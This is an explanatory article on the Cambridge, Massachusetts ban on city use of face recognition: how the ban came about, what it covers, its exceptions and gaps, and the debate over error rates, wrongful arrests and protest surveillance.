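# The ban on city use of face recognition in Cambridge, Massachusetts

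## How Cambridge came to ban city use of face recognition

On 13 January 2020, the City Council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted 9-0 to forbid city departments to use face recognition, meaning software that compares digital representations of faces to verify or find out who someone is. The ban also covers information obtained from such software. Cambridge was the fourth municipality in the state to pass such a ban. The Harvard Crimson reported that a 2018 ordinance had previously let city officials use face recognition with the council's approval. Under the ban, the council would have to change the law before it could grant a department's request.

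A ban, as used here, has no end date. A moratorium is meant to last only until lawmakers adopt rules for using the technology, and civil liberties groups were seeking one from the state legislature in the same months. Campaigners in 2019 often argued for both at once, which affects how that year's polls should be read.

### How face recognition works

A face recognition program finds a face in an image and uses a trained neural network to turn it into a faceprint, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. Developers train the network to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people. To compare two faces, the program calculates a similarity score from their faceprints. It reports a match if the score reaches a threshold, which the vendor or the user has to choose.

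Face verification compares one face with one stored faceprint, as when a phone checks the face in front of its camera against its owner's faceprint before unlocking. Face identification compares one image with a gallery of many known faces, such as driver's license photos or mugshots, and returns the entries that score highest.

Suppose a detective has a still from a shop's camera and searches a gallery of 10,000 people, with one photograph of each. The program scores each photograph from 0 to 1, and the threshold is 0.80. It returns three candidates: A at 0.91, B at 0.86 and C at 0.82. A fourth person, D, scored 0.78 and does not appear. At most one of the three candidates can be the person in the still, so at least two are false positives, matches reported between images of two different people. All three are false positives if the gallery has no photograph of the person in the still. The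 highest-scoring candidate may also be wrong, since the right answer might be B, or it might be D, whose license photo is ten years old. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would remove B and C, while lowering it to 0.75 would add D, probably along with more false positives.

Searching a larger gallery also produces more false matches. If a program wrongly matches two strangers once in every 5,000 comparisons, a stranger who picks up a phone has a 1 in 5,000 chance of unlocking it. The same program will return, on average, two false candidates when it searches 10,000 strangers and 200 when it searches a million. An error rate that is tolerable for verification can therefore be a serious problem for identification.

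Local police in Massachusetts could already obtain face recognition results without owning the software. Kade Crockford, who directs the Technology for Liberty Program at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts, described two photo databases available to police when speaking to reporters in June 2019, according to the public broadcaster GBH. The state's Registry of Motor Vehicles had used face recognition since 2006 and let law enforcement submit images for comparison with its database, and the State Police allowed searches against mugshots.

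### The 2018 ordinance and its approval rule

Cambridge began regulating surveillance equipment before it addressed face recognition specifically. *The Appeal*'s "Cambridge Asserts Community Control over Surveillance Technology" traces local concern to at least 2009, when the federal Department of Homeland Security installed eight cameras on the city's streets. After a public outcry, nobody turned them on. In September 2016 the ACLU started a national effort to pass local laws that give elected councils a say over police surveillance. The city, its residents and the ACLU of Massachusetts then negotiated for two years.

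The council unanimously adopted the Surveillance Technology Ordinance, chapter 2.128 of the municipal code, on 10 December 2018. Its main rule requires the city to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. According to the City of Cambridge's *City Manager Submits Surveillance Technology Documents to City Council and the Public* (2019), the city manager must send the council an impact report before the city seeks funds for or acquires a surveillance technology, uses one in a way the council has not approved, or agrees to share the technology or its data with an outside body. The report form covers how the technology works, its purpose, where and when the department will deploy it, its cost and its effect on privacy. After approval, departments must report each year on complaints, violations, costs, results and any disproportionate effect on particular communities.

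This rule covered face recognition as one technology among many. An April 2018 draft, the City of Cambridge's *Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2018), listed 17 kinds of covered equipment, from license plate readers to x-ray vans, and put facial, voice, iris and gait recognition in a single entry. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *Cambridge passes law requiring community control of police surveillance* also listed face recognition software and databases among the technologies covered by the adopted ordinance. A police request for face recognition would have gone through the same process as one for a license plate reader, and the council could have approved it.

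The police could do more without the council's approval than other departments could. The City of Cambridge's *Surveillance Use Policy* (2019), a draft from that November, let them use an unapproved technology in an emergency if they reported it within 90 days of the emergency's end. It also let them acquire surveillance data from bodies outside the city, or share it with them, without asking the council first. It is unclear whether this second exception covered a search that the Registry ran for a Cambridge detective. The April 2018 draft of the ordinance defined surveillance data as the product of technology that the city had acquired or that someone operated at its direction, and a search run on request might or might not have met that definition. If it did, the approval rule was weakest in the situation where a Cambridge officer was most likely to encounter face recognition.

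Police Commissioner Branville Bard supported the 2018 ordinance, saying it created "the type of transparency and protocols we strive to deliver". The review it set up is still running. The City of Cambridge's *The Public Safety Committee* (2026) announced a hearing for 20 May 2026 on items from the annual surveillance report.

Crockford, in *Cambridge City Council passes surveillance oversight ordinance in unanimous vote* (2018), wrote that the ordinance would take effect nine months after passage, which means September 2019. The city manager submitted the first use policy, impact reports and annual report for the council meeting of 9 December 2019, more than four months after an outright ban on face recognition was proposed.

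### "Press Pause on Face Surveillance"

In the meantime, the ACLU of Massachusetts had launched a campaign called "Press Pause on Face Surveillance" on 18 June 2019. Campaigners use "face surveillance" to mean government use of face recognition, including searches with a single photograph as well as live tracking by camera. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *Massachusetts voters strongly support pausing use of unregulated face recognition technology* gives the campaign's aim as public education and a statewide moratorium.

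Two state bills would have created a moratorium: S.1385, from Senator Cynthia Creem, and H.1538, from Representative David Rogers. Creem's bill, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act establishing a moratorium on face recognition* (2019), would have barred state and local bodies from acquiring, possessing or using face recognition, or using information from another operator's system, until the legislature passed a statute authorizing it. That statute would have to name the permitted users and purposes, set rules for keeping and sharing data, protect due process and free speech, and require accuracy audits with separate rates by gender, skin color and age. Until then, the government could not use improperly obtained results as evidence, and anyone could sue over a violation. The bill applied the same rules to recognizing people by voice or gait.

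Crockford defended the pause, calling face recognition "a relatively complex area for regulation" that needed time for debate over where to draw lines. Governor Charlie Baker was less supportive, telling reporters that June that the issue was largely one for the federal government and that his administration was not ready to file legislation.

The campaign also sought bans in individual cities. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *Press Pause on Face Surveillance* (2019) lists Cambridge among seven municipalities where the organization worked to pass them. Other groups also campaigned. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *Massachusetts ready to press pause on face surveillance* refers to a coalition of more than 50 organizations, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged its supporters to write to their legislators in favor of the two bills. On 27 August 2019, officials from Somerville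 and Cambridge joined Congresswoman Ayanna Pressley at a community event near public housing in Somerville. Pressley called the technology "untested, biased", which MassLive quoted in the title of *‘It’s untested, biased’* (2019).

The campaign's most quoted figures came from a poll that the ACLU of Massachusetts sponsored and released on launch day. Beacon Research telephoned 503 Massachusetts voters between 22 and 29 May 2019, and the poll had a margin of error of 4 percentage points. The firm asked whether they were for or against "pausing the use of face recognition surveillance by state government" until the state had rules for it. The 79% support cited in the campaign's literature combines the 59% who strongly supported the pause with the 20% who somewhat supported it. Another 19% were opposed. The second headline figure, 91%, combines the 69% who thought it very important that Massachusetts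 pass laws regulating government use with the 22% who thought it somewhat important.

The published slides, Beacon Research's *Massachusetts Statewide Poll* (2019), include no question about a permanent ban or about use by cities. A voter who wanted police to have face recognition under clear rules could have answered yes to both questions above. The poll is therefore good evidence of support for the state bills but weak evidence of support for Cambridge's ban. Campaigners did not always make this distinction. The ACLU of Massachusetts' flyer *Why We Need a Ban on Face Surveillance* cites the 79% figure, which measured support for a moratorium.

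The survey's wording may also have raised the numbers. If the questions were asked in numbered order, respondents had heard a definition of the technology as one that tracks people "without their knowledge" before they were asked about a pause, and then a series of statements about it, including that it lets the government follow people continuously in real time. The definition seems to have had little effect. Among voters who had already heard of the technology, 60% were more concerned about misuse than hopeful about benefits, compared with 63% of all voters after the definition. The effect of the later statements on the 79% is unknown because the survey had no comparison group that didn't hear them.

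Support for the moratorium stood at 84% among Democrats, 82% among independents and 50% among Republicans, which the ACLU of Massachusetts called wide bipartisan support. The Republican figure also calls for caution, because Republicans made up 14% of the sample, or about 70 people, and the margin of error is roughly 12 points either way.

### From the July proposal to the January vote

Neighboring Somerville passed its ban nine days after the campaign's launch, and Cambridge took up its own within weeks. In *Cambridge to take up face surveillance ban*, the ACLU of Massachusetts asked residents to send the council written testimony for a measure that Mayor Marc McGovern and Councillors Craig Kelley and Sumbul Siddiqui would introduce on 30 July 2019.

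The measure amended the 2018 ordinance, which already gave the council a veto, so its sponsors had to explain why that was not enough. In their order, which the Tenth Amendment Center (2019) quoted, they acknowledged the "existing check" but said that the threats to civil rights and civil liberties "unique to face recognition technology warrant its outright ban". The approval rule had not yet taken effect, so they could not point to any failure of it and based their case on the technology itself and its use elsewhere.

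The Harvard Crimson reported that the council voted unanimously at the July meeting to send the amendment to its Public Safety Committee for a hearing. The meeting lasted six hours, including nearly three of public testimony, and many of the speakers had come about affordable housing and marijuana shops. Gizmodo first reported in *Another U.S. City Moves to Ban Face Recognition* that the proposal had become law, then corrected the article.

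McGovern's office told Gizmodo that Kelley still had to schedule the Public Safety Committee hearing, after which the Ordinance Committee would take up the amendment and then the full council would vote. McGovern expected the process to finish by the end of the year at the latest. It took until the second week of January, by which time Cambridge had held a council election and McGovern was no longer mayor.

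The public records consulted include no minutes of either committee's hearing on the amendment, so it is unclear who testified, what objections councillors heard and whether the committees altered the text. They also include no statement from the Cambridge Police Department for or against the ban. Bard's support for the 2018 ordinance does not indicate the department's position on the ban, because that law let the police ask for face recognition and the amendment did not. At the final meeting, according to GBH, McGovern said he had "tremendous faith in our police commissioner and our police department" and based his case for the ban on misuse by other governments.

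McGovern also said that Cambridge needed to hold off until surveillance could be proven safe. That is an argument for a moratorium, but the council adopted a ban with no end date. In a statement on the night of the vote, the ACLU of Massachusetts again urged the legislature to pass a statewide moratorium.

### The order of the Massachusetts bans

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first major American city to ban government use of face recognition. Eight Massachusetts municipalities followed over the next two and a half years.

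| Municipality | Date of adoption |
|---|---|
| Somerville | 27 June 2019 |
| Brookline | December 2019 |
| Northampton | 19 December 2019 |
| Cambridge | 13 January 2020 |
| Springfield | February 2020 |
| Boston | 24 June 2020 |
| Easthampton | July 2020 |
| Worcester | December 2021 |

Somerville's ban was the first on the East Coast, according to WBUR's *Somerville Bans Government Use of Facial Recognition Tech* (2019). Springfield's council advanced a measure on the same Monday as the Cambridge vote and passed it the next month, but it is unclear whether that measure was a ban. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *5 Years of Delivering Results* counts it as one, but links to an announcement whose web address describes the measure as a moratorium.

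Cambridge's vote appeared to make it the largest city outside California with a ban, as Boston.com noted in *Cambridge becomes the largest Massachusetts city to ban facial recognition* (2020). Cambridge lost that position the next month if the measure in Springfield, a larger city, counts as a ban, and otherwise by June 2020, when Boston's council voted unanimously for a ban.

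## What the ban forbids, what it allows and whom it binds

The council added the ban to the municipal code as section 2.128.075, in the same chapter as the 2018 approval rule. The section is titled "Prohibition on City's Acquisition and/or Use of Face Recognition Technology", according to the *Final Report* (2022) of the Special Commission, a body that the state legislature created after the ban to study how public agencies use face recognition.

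The ban covers both face recognition technology and information obtained from it. If it didn't cover the information, detectives could still use the results of searches that the Registry of Motor Vehicles or the State Police ran for them.

The word "acquisition" matters when a city buys a product with face recognition built in. The Dorchester Reporter (2020) wrote that Boston's police were then planning a camera upgrade that included a face recognition module, which they promised to keep switched off. If the Cambridge section is as broad as its title, Cambridge could not buy such a module even if it made the same promise.

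The title and the press reports do not show whether the section has exemptions, how it treats a face recognition match that a department receives without asking, or what a person can do about a breach. Answering those questions requires the section's full text.

### The word "intentionally"

Boston.com's report of the vote, *Cambridge becomes the largest Massachusetts city to ban facial recognition*, described a ban on "intentionally accessing or using" the technology. Neither the Harvard Crimson's description of the ban nor the section's title includes "intentionally". Whether the word comes from the ordinance or from the reporter is unconfirmed.

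The difference would matter most when access is accidental. For example, an officer might open a bulletin about a burglary and find the name of a suspect whom another agency identified with face recognition. Opening the file may have breached the ban unless its text says "intentionally", in which case the officer has done nothing wrong so far.

The word would give less protection for what the officer does next, because looking up the suspect's address while knowing where the name came from is an intentional use of the information. An officer who never learns how the other agency found the name would still be protected, which gives police a reason not to ask.

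### Whom the ban binds

The ban applies to city departments, including the police. It does not apply to the State Police, the Registry of Motor Vehicles, federal agencies, businesses, private universities or residents.

The ban's effect on companies that work for the city is less certain. Somerville's ban covers agents, contractors, subcontractors and vendors as well as officers and employees (City of Somerville, 2019). If Cambridge's section has no similar language, a security firm guarding a city building might argue that the ban does not apply to it. The city could answer that when a contractor uses face recognition on a department's behalf, the department is using it too.

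Northampton's ban is narrower. *An Ordinance Prohibiting the Use of Face Surveillance Systems* (2019) forbids city officials to spend city resources to obtain, retain, access or use a face surveillance system, but has no separate rule on information from one. A Northampton detective who received a free search result from the State Police could argue that the city had spent nothing, although the time spent requesting it is arguably a city resource. That argument would not help a Cambridge detective, because Cambridge's ban covers the result itself.

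Springfield's measure is a moratorium. According to the Special Commission, it restricts city use until the police department proposes rules and the council approves them. Cambridge therefore remained the largest Massachusetts city with a ban until Boston passed one in June 2020.

### Exceptions in the older parts of the chapter

The 2018 ordinance's exception for police emergencies could cause a dispute about what the ban forbids. The City of Cambridge's April 2018 draft required the commissioner or a designee to believe in good faith that danger of death, physical injury, or significant property damage or loss made the technology necessary. The exception applied "notwithstanding the provisions of this Chapter", and the ban is now one of those provisions. If the adopted ordinance kept that wording, a police lawyer could argue that the exception permits a face recognition search for a kidnapped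 child.

The argument against that reading is stronger. The draft let the police act in an emergency without first following the chapter, but it required them to send the council an impact report within 90 days of the emergency's end. It therefore only postponed the approval process, and the ban provides no way to approve face recognition. The sponsors also asked for an "outright ban", and courts often give a later, specific prohibition priority over an earlier, general permission. Still, an explicit rule against emergency use in section 2.128.075 would be safer than this reasoning, and it is unclear whether the section has one.

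The 2019 draft policy exempts surveillance data from outside bodies from the need for the council's permission, but this exemption does not authorize anything the council has since forbidden.

Boston's ban includes exemptions. The Dorchester Reporter described one for specific criminal investigations, provided the data did not come from city-owned cameras, and another for systems that only check a user's identity, as on a phone. These exemptions do not apply in Cambridge, and it is unconfirmed whether Cambridge's ban has equivalents.

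### How the ban applies in particular cases

The ban would forbid Cambridge police to use a name that the State Police found through face recognition, because the name would be information obtained from the technology. Suppose a Cambridge detective has a still from a shop's camera and wants the State Police to search for the person in it. State Police staff at the Commonwealth Fusion Center, which handles such requests, would compare the still with the Registry's gallery of nearly six million images. Since July 2021, state law has generally required a court order for such a search, but the order does not override a city's own limits on its police.

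The request itself is probably a breach too, since the State Police would run the search only because the detective asked. Boston and Brookline are more explicit about this. The Special Commission found that both forbid agreements with third parties to obtain face surveillance or information derived from it. Boston City Council's *Report of Committee Chair* (2020) also describes a bar on such agreements. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had asked the Boston council to close a loophole that might have let police ask others to collect face recognition evidence for them, and later reported that the council had done so. In Cambridge, the rule on information removes most of the incentive to ask, whether or not the section mentions third parties.

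A match that another agency sends without being asked is harder to deal with. State law lets police receive such evidence as long as no public agency knowingly solicited it or helped obtain it in breach of the state's rules. The Cambridge ban, as the press described it, would still prevent the department from using the match. But a detective cannot forget a suspect's name after reading it, and if the detective shows a witness that suspect's photograph because of the match, the department has used the match, even if the case file mentions only the witness. A workable exception for matches received unintentionally would have to specify what the officer should do next, such as deleting the result or recording its arrival.

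The FBI may run its own search on a Cambridge crime, because a city ordinance cannot control a federal agency. Such searches are plausible, given a 2021 federal survey cited by the Special Commission in which 20 of 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers reported owning face recognition systems or using those of others. If the FBI makes the arrest and federal prosecutors bring the case, the ban may never affect the case. If an agent passes the name to a Cambridge detective, the detective is in the same position as one who receives an unsolicited match.

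A federal face recognition search could also use Cambridge's own recordings. The Cambridge Police Department's *Public Safety Surveillance Cameras* (2025), a policy for cameras in public areas, allows the release of footage to outside law enforcement agencies. Requests must name a specific date, time period and place, but the policy does not forbid the recipient from running face recognition on the footage. Releasing a recording is not in itself a use of face recognition, but sending it so that another agency will run a search and report back would be much closer to the detective's request to the State Police.

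An employee who unlocks a personal phone by face is using face verification, but no city department has acquired or used the technology. A phone that the city buys is a harder case. Boston's ban and the state law both exempt user authentication, while Cambridge's position depends partly on a definition of face recognition that the council's sponsors proposed adding to the chapter, as EFF's *Amend Chapter 2.128 Surveillance Technology Ordinance* shows. If that definition covers verification and the section has no exemption, a literal reading would forbid unlocking the phone by face, though an employee could avoid the problem by using a passcode. The city could also argue that the ban is aimed at surveillance, and the April 2018 draft did exclude information that people knowingly and voluntarily provide.

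The city's ban does not stop a shop or private university in Cambridge from using face recognition. University police are separate from the city's police, but the state court-order rule covers them. If a shop sends the Cambridge police a match, the rule on information applies. If it sends only the video, officers may watch it and try to recognize the person themselves.

### Remedies for a breach

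The April 2018 draft had a one-sentence clause assigning enforcement to the city manager or a designee. It neither gave residents a right to sue nor excluded improperly obtained evidence from court. If the adopted chapter kept that clause and the ban added nothing to it, a person whom the police wrongly identified would have to rely on the city manager, who runs the city's departments, to act against one of them. A court might still grant a remedy under general law.

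At EFF's suggestion, Boston's council made private enforcement easier by providing attorney fees for anyone who successfully sues the city over a violation. EFF argued that otherwise only wealthy individuals and well-funded organizations could enforce the ban. A resident whose privacy was clearly breached may have lost little money, so a lawsuit could cost far more than it recovers.

To remove the benefit of breaking its ban, Somerville barred data collected in violation of it, and evidence derived from that data, from any trial, hearing or other proceeding before an authority "subject to the jurisdiction of the City of Somerville". That phrase severely limits the clause, because criminal trials take place in state and federal courts, which a city does not control. The clause probably has the most effect in city disciplinary or licensing hearings. A similar clause in Cambridge would have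 the same weakness.

### Annual reports and police cameras

Cambridge relies heavily on its departments to report their own violations. In its 2019 form for the annual surveillance report, the city asks each department to list known violations of the surveillance policy, explain why they happened and describe what the department did to find and correct them. A breach of the ban should appear in that report, because the policy forbids any use that the ordinance does not permit.

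The form is less useful for detecting searches by other agencies. It has a question about which outside bodies received the department's surveillance data, when and for what purpose, but none about results the department received. A detective's request to the State Police could therefore go unreported unless someone recognized it as a violation.

The annual reports are due by 1 March. The council received the 2026 report on 9 March. The City of Cambridge's notice of the May hearing mentions no breach of the face recognition ban, but it is only an agenda. It is unconfirmed whether any annual report since 2020 has recorded a breach.

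The police camera policy, which took effect on 24 June 2025, mostly follows the ban. It covers permanently installed cameras such as those in Central Square. The Harvard Crimson reported that the Central Square cameras do not provide face or license plate recognition. The policy forbids the department to search stored video with face recognition, use biometric technology for "passive searches of the public" or build a database of photographs from the footage. A police unit must log every request for footage and audit the system quarterly.

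One exception is hard to reconcile with the ban. With their direct supervisor's approval, officers may use "recognition software" to analyze a recording of a particular incident if they have reason to believe that a specific suspect, or a person in need of assistance, appears in it. The policy does not define the software, which could conceivably mean a program that recognizes cars or clothing. But the exception comes directly after the rules against face recognition, so it most likely relaxes those rules.

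On that reading, an officer could compare the faces in a recording with a photograph of a known person. This is closer to verification than to searching a gallery, but press reports of the ban mention no allowance for it. A police policy cannot override an ordinance, and this one commits the department to following the city's surveillance law. Unless section 2.128.075 has a matching exemption, the exception gives officers no lawful power to use face recognition, though it could mislead them into thinking a supervisor's approval is enough. It is unclear whether anyone has relied on the exception.

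### The license plate readers of 2025

License plate readers fall under the approval rule, not the ban, so the city can use them if the council approves. In February 2025 the council approved 15 to 20 fixed readers, according to *Cambridge Police Department* in the Atlas of Surveillance, a public database of police technology. The city then contracted with Flock Safety, which sells them.

The next month, city lawyers said the council could not shut down a surveillance program after approving it, and privacy advocates disagreed, according to BINJ (2025), a Boston nonprofit news outlet. The April 2018 draft gives the lawyers' view some support, since it did not expressly let councillors withdraw their approval. If they found a technology's benefits too small or its safeguards too weak after reading an annual report, the draft let them send the city manager recommended changes or ask the manager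 for a further report.

Despite the legal disagreement, the council ordered a temporary shutdown of Flock's license plate readers in October. Councillors were concerned that Flock's data could reach federal agencies such as Customs and Border Protection, according to *Cambridge Ends Contract With License Plate Reader* (2025). The city deactivated and removed 16 readers late that month.

In late November, Flock technicians installed two more cameras without the city's knowledge, under a work order that was still open. The City of Cambridge's *Statement on the Flock Safety ALPR Contract Termination* (2025) called this a "material breach of our trust" and announced the end of the contract. The Record's *Flock cameras remained active in two cities* reported that Eugene, Oregon, also found Flock devices operating after officials had asked for a shutdown.

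Police Commissioner Christine Elow defended the technology as "incredibly valuable to public safety" when properly governed, according to Cambridge Day (2025). Flock's representative, Kevin Kane, said that there had been no data breaches during the company's work with Cambridge and that Flock deletes data after 30 days.

Cambridge learned about the two cameras because Flock told it. Breaches of the face recognition ban could also go unnoticed, since a search that a detective requests by email would be even harder for the city to discover than a camera on a pole.

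The city has said it will evaluate license plate readers thoroughly and discuss them again with the council and residents. The council can then approve new readers under the 2018 procedure, but the ban prevents it from approving face recognition the same way.

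## The arguments for a ban and the objections to them

The sponsors of the Cambridge ban argued that face recognition makes more mistakes about women and people of color, and that governments use it against minorities and protesters. They said these dangers justified a ban even though the council could already refuse a department's request to use it. The fullest police reply came in 2021, in evidence to the state's Special Commission, more than a year after Cambridge had voted.

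### Error rates for women and people with darker skin

According to Eggerton's *Cambridge Mayor Proposes Ban on City Use of Facial Recognition*, the sponsors' order cited a 2018 study from MIT and Microsoft. The ACLU of Massachusetts also pointed to MIT research in its call for testimony that July, citing "inaccuracy rates of up to 35 percent" for Black women. That figure matches the main result of a study of commercial face analysis software.

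For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They wanted roughly equal numbers of women and men and of people with lighter and darker skin, which existing photo collections lacked. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale. The researchers then ran the portraits through programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The error rates for women with darker skin were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM. No program had an error rate above 0.8% for men with lighter skin. Differences in photo quality between countries did not fully explain the gap. Among the South African portraits, which were the most consistent, Microsoft's program made mistakes only about women with darker skin.

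The three programs classified each face as female or male and did not compare it with other faces to identify the person. An error rate of 34.7% is very poor for this task, since a coin toss would be wrong half the time, but it is not the chance that police software will mistake a Black woman for someone else. Buolamwini and Gebru left identification and verification to future work, so their study did not measure error rates for face recognition. It still gave councillors good reason to ask vendors for separate error rates by group, because programs that were right about 88% to 94% of the time overall had failed badly on one group.

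The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory, published error rates by demographic group on 19 December 2019, less than four weeks before the Cambridge vote. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs from government files. In one-to-one comparisons, false positives, in which the software matches photographs of two different people, were often 10 to more than 100 times as frequent in some groups as in others. With good-quality application photographs, false positive rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans, although some algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces. Women had more false positives than men. Rates of false negatives, in which the software fails to match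 two photographs of the same person, usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3.

NIST ran one-to-many searches on 1.6 million American mugshots and found higher false positive rates for African American women. But for some highly accurate search algorithms, the differences in false positives between groups were "undetectable". Rank One Computing, which sells face recognition, relied on this finding in its testimony to the Special Commission. It said that governments buy top-tier algorithms from companies such as NEC, Idemia and itself, not the weaker ones in the test.

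The ACLU of Massachusetts replied that NIST had used standardized photographs, such as mugshots and visa portraits, while police often have only a poor image from a surveillance camera. Grother and colleagues described another limit of their results, which is that in a police investigation the user may set the threshold to zero, so that every search returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50. If the person in the police image is not in the gallery, all 50 are wrong, whatever that person's race or sex. A human reviewer then has to reject them. Grother and colleagues cited studies which found that people are often bad at this and that their accuracy varies with their own demographic group and that of the faces. A better algorithm is more likely to list the right person, but a reviewer can still choose a lookalike.

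Face recognition has become much more accurate since then. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the error rate in NIST's mugshot searches fell by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025. The best program missed about one correct match in 2,000 at a threshold that produced a false match in about one search in 300. In June 2026, Grother told a meeting in *Face Recognition* that a leading program will always find a person if the gallery has a recent enough photograph and the search image is good enough. A still from a shop's camera may not be good enough. The caveats on his slides included twins, covered faces and demographic differences, and he warned that very low-resolution images can produce false positives.

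False positive rates still differ widely between groups. The Federation of American Scientists calculated that among the ten best one-to-one programs in NIST's 2025 results, the rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. The chief scientist of a face recognition company told the federation that the difference between racial groups in practice is closer to 1.5 times, but the federation gave no data for that estimate.

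For searches, NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives examples of false positive rates about 200 times higher for East Asian women, and 19 times higher for West African women, than for Eastern European women. In another example, no group's rate was more than 3 times that of Eastern European women. NIST warns that these ratios depend on the gallery, because a larger number of similar people gives the software more chances to make a false match. The gallery had 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which is far too few to explain a 200-fold difference. It had fewer than half as many West African women as Eastern European women, which should have lowered the West African women's rate.

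The choice of software therefore matters a great deal. When the Special Commission reported, the Registry of Motor Vehicles used Idemia's system. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including one of 12 million people, and had placed in the top tier for fairness in false positives. It is unclear whether the Registry uses the version that earned those results. The sponsors' claim about unequal errors is better supported now than when they made it, but it applies to some products much more than others.

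### False matches and wrongful arrests

In October 2019, while the Cambridge proposal was in committee, the ACLU of Massachusetts tried to show what such errors could mean for familiar people. *Facial recognition technology falsely identifies famous athletes* describes how the organization used Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition software, to compare official headshots of 188 New England athletes with 20,000 arrest photographs. The software falsely matched 27 of the athletes, about one in seven. One was Duron Harmon of the New England Patriots, who then called for a pause on government use of the technology.

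The test involved 3.76 million comparisons. If each of the 27 athletes had one false match, the software made about one mistake in every 139,000 comparisons. Even at that rate, a search of the Registry's nearly six million images would return about 43 false candidates.

Amazon argued that the ACLU was using the software incorrectly, Business Insider reported. Amazon's documentation recommended a threshold of 99% for uses such as law enforcement. The ACLU's announcement does not give the threshold for the athlete test, but the ACLU of Northern California used the default of 80% in a similar test of California legislators, according to Biometric Update's *ACLU calls out Amazon biometrics in fight to ban facial recognition*. The recommended threshold would probably have removed many of the false matches. However, a prominent police customer had acknowledged lowering the threshold or using none,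 according to a response reported by Vice. The athlete test is therefore evidence of how the product could perform for careless users, not of how well it could perform at its best. It is also weak evidence of racial bias, because the announcement does not break down the false matches by race.

The arrest of Robert Williams became public in June 2020, five months after the Cambridge vote. Police in Michigan had arrested Williams, a Black man, in front of his wife and two young daughters because face recognition falsely matched him to a poor surveillance photograph in a theft investigation. The ACLU's *Boston Bans Face Recognition Surveillance* (2020) cited his arrest on the day Boston's council passed its ban. Williams later told the Special Commission that the arrest had caused lasting harm to his health, family, work and finances.

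By March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, mostly of Black people, had been linked to false matches, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him with a grainy photograph of a hooded, partly covered face. The police had no corroborating evidence. Officers could have prevented his arrest, and several of the others, by checking the matches properly.

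The nine known wrongful arrests are few compared with the 2,878 arrests that New York City's police made with the help of face recognition in their first five years of using it. Two members of the Special Commission noted that the department ran 22,069 searches between October 2016 and October 2019 with no reported false arrests. But these figures do not give a reliable error rate. Suspects who never learn that police used face recognition cannot report that it led to their arrest, so the true number may be much higher than nine.

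### Tracking and protest

More accurate software would reduce the risk of a false arrest, but it would also make people easier to follow. The ACLU of Massachusetts told Cambridge residents that the technology was dangerous both when it did not work and "when it does". An ordinary camera records everyone who walks past, but someone has to watch hours of video to find a particular person. With face recognition, an official could search the recordings from many cameras at once and list the protests, clinics and churches the person had visited. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts told GBH that this would turn every government camera in a public place into a tracking device.

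The sponsors also argued that the technology can have a "chilling effect" on free speech, meaning that people may stay away from a protest if they expect the police to identify them. In their proposal, which Gizmodo quoted, they cited China's treatment of ethnic minorities and the police response to protests in Baltimore. At the final meeting, according to GBH, Marc McGovern cited the targeting of protesters in Hong Kong, the events in Baltimore, and the use of driver's license photos in Florida.

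In mainland China, officials used a large face recognition system to track Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority, by their physical appearance. This shows how far a government can go when it has many cameras and few legal limits. It is less useful for predicting what the Cambridge police would do under an elected council, independent courts and the 2018 ordinance. Sorting people by ethnicity is also a different task from identifying them, although a government can combine the two. McGovern's Hong Kong example has a similar limit, but it is more relevant to his concern about protests.

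Baltimore is the most relevant example because it involved an American city's police. After Freddie Gray, a Black man, died in April 2015 from an injury suffered in police custody, officers used face recognition to identify and arrest some of the protesters. They did not need constant tracking to do this, because a single photograph of a crowd can be enough to identify someone. Supporters of police use could answer that officers may properly arrest protesters who have committed crimes, and neither Gizmodo's account nor GBH's specifies the charges. But face recognition can still deter people who have done nothing wrong, because the police have to search for a face before they know whose it is, and those people may not want their names in a police file.

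According to McGovern, authorities in the Florida case shared information with the FBI and Immigration and Customs Enforcement through driver's license photographs. People give a motor vehicle agency their photograph so they can drive, and other agencies can then use it for a different purpose. But the Massachusetts Registry of Motor Vehicles, which holds those photographs, is a state agency, so the example supports a state law more than a city ban.

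The examples show that governments have used face recognition against minorities and protesters, but not how many people stay away from protests because of it. Researchers could test that by asking similar groups how willing they would be to attend a protest, after telling only some of the groups that police would use face recognition there. Even without that measurement, the Baltimore example is a reasonable basis for concern in a city where people often come to demonstrate.

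### The case for regulated use

The sponsors had some reason to think the approval rule was not enough. A council under pressure after a serious crime might approve a request and then find the decision hard to reverse, a problem that arose with the license plate readers in 2025. A stricter approval rule could provide some of a ban's protection, for example if it excluded live tracking and made every approval expire after a year.

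Police chiefs who gave evidence to the Special Commission wanted broadly similar rules. William Brooks, the police chief of Norwood, Massachusetts, and a commission member, compared face recognition with an anonymous tip line. When a caller names Bob Jones as a robber, detectives treat the name as a lead and look for evidence, such as fingerprints in a stolen car or an eyewitness who picks out Jones from a set of photographs. If they find nothing, they drop the tip. Brooks argued that a tip line does not cause wrongful convictions, and that a face recognition result leads to injustice only if police arrest someone without corroborating the result.

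The comparison describes well how police should treat a match. But a caller may have a reason to suspect Jones, whereas the software selects people only because they look like the person in the image. An eyewitness who then picks out Jones may be reacting to the same resemblance, so the identification is much weaker corroboration than a fingerprint. Officers can weaken it further by hinting at the answer, which the Federation of American Scientists reported has happened in some cases. Brooks's point about convictions also leaves out the harm to someone like Williams, whom police arrested and jailed on a false match.

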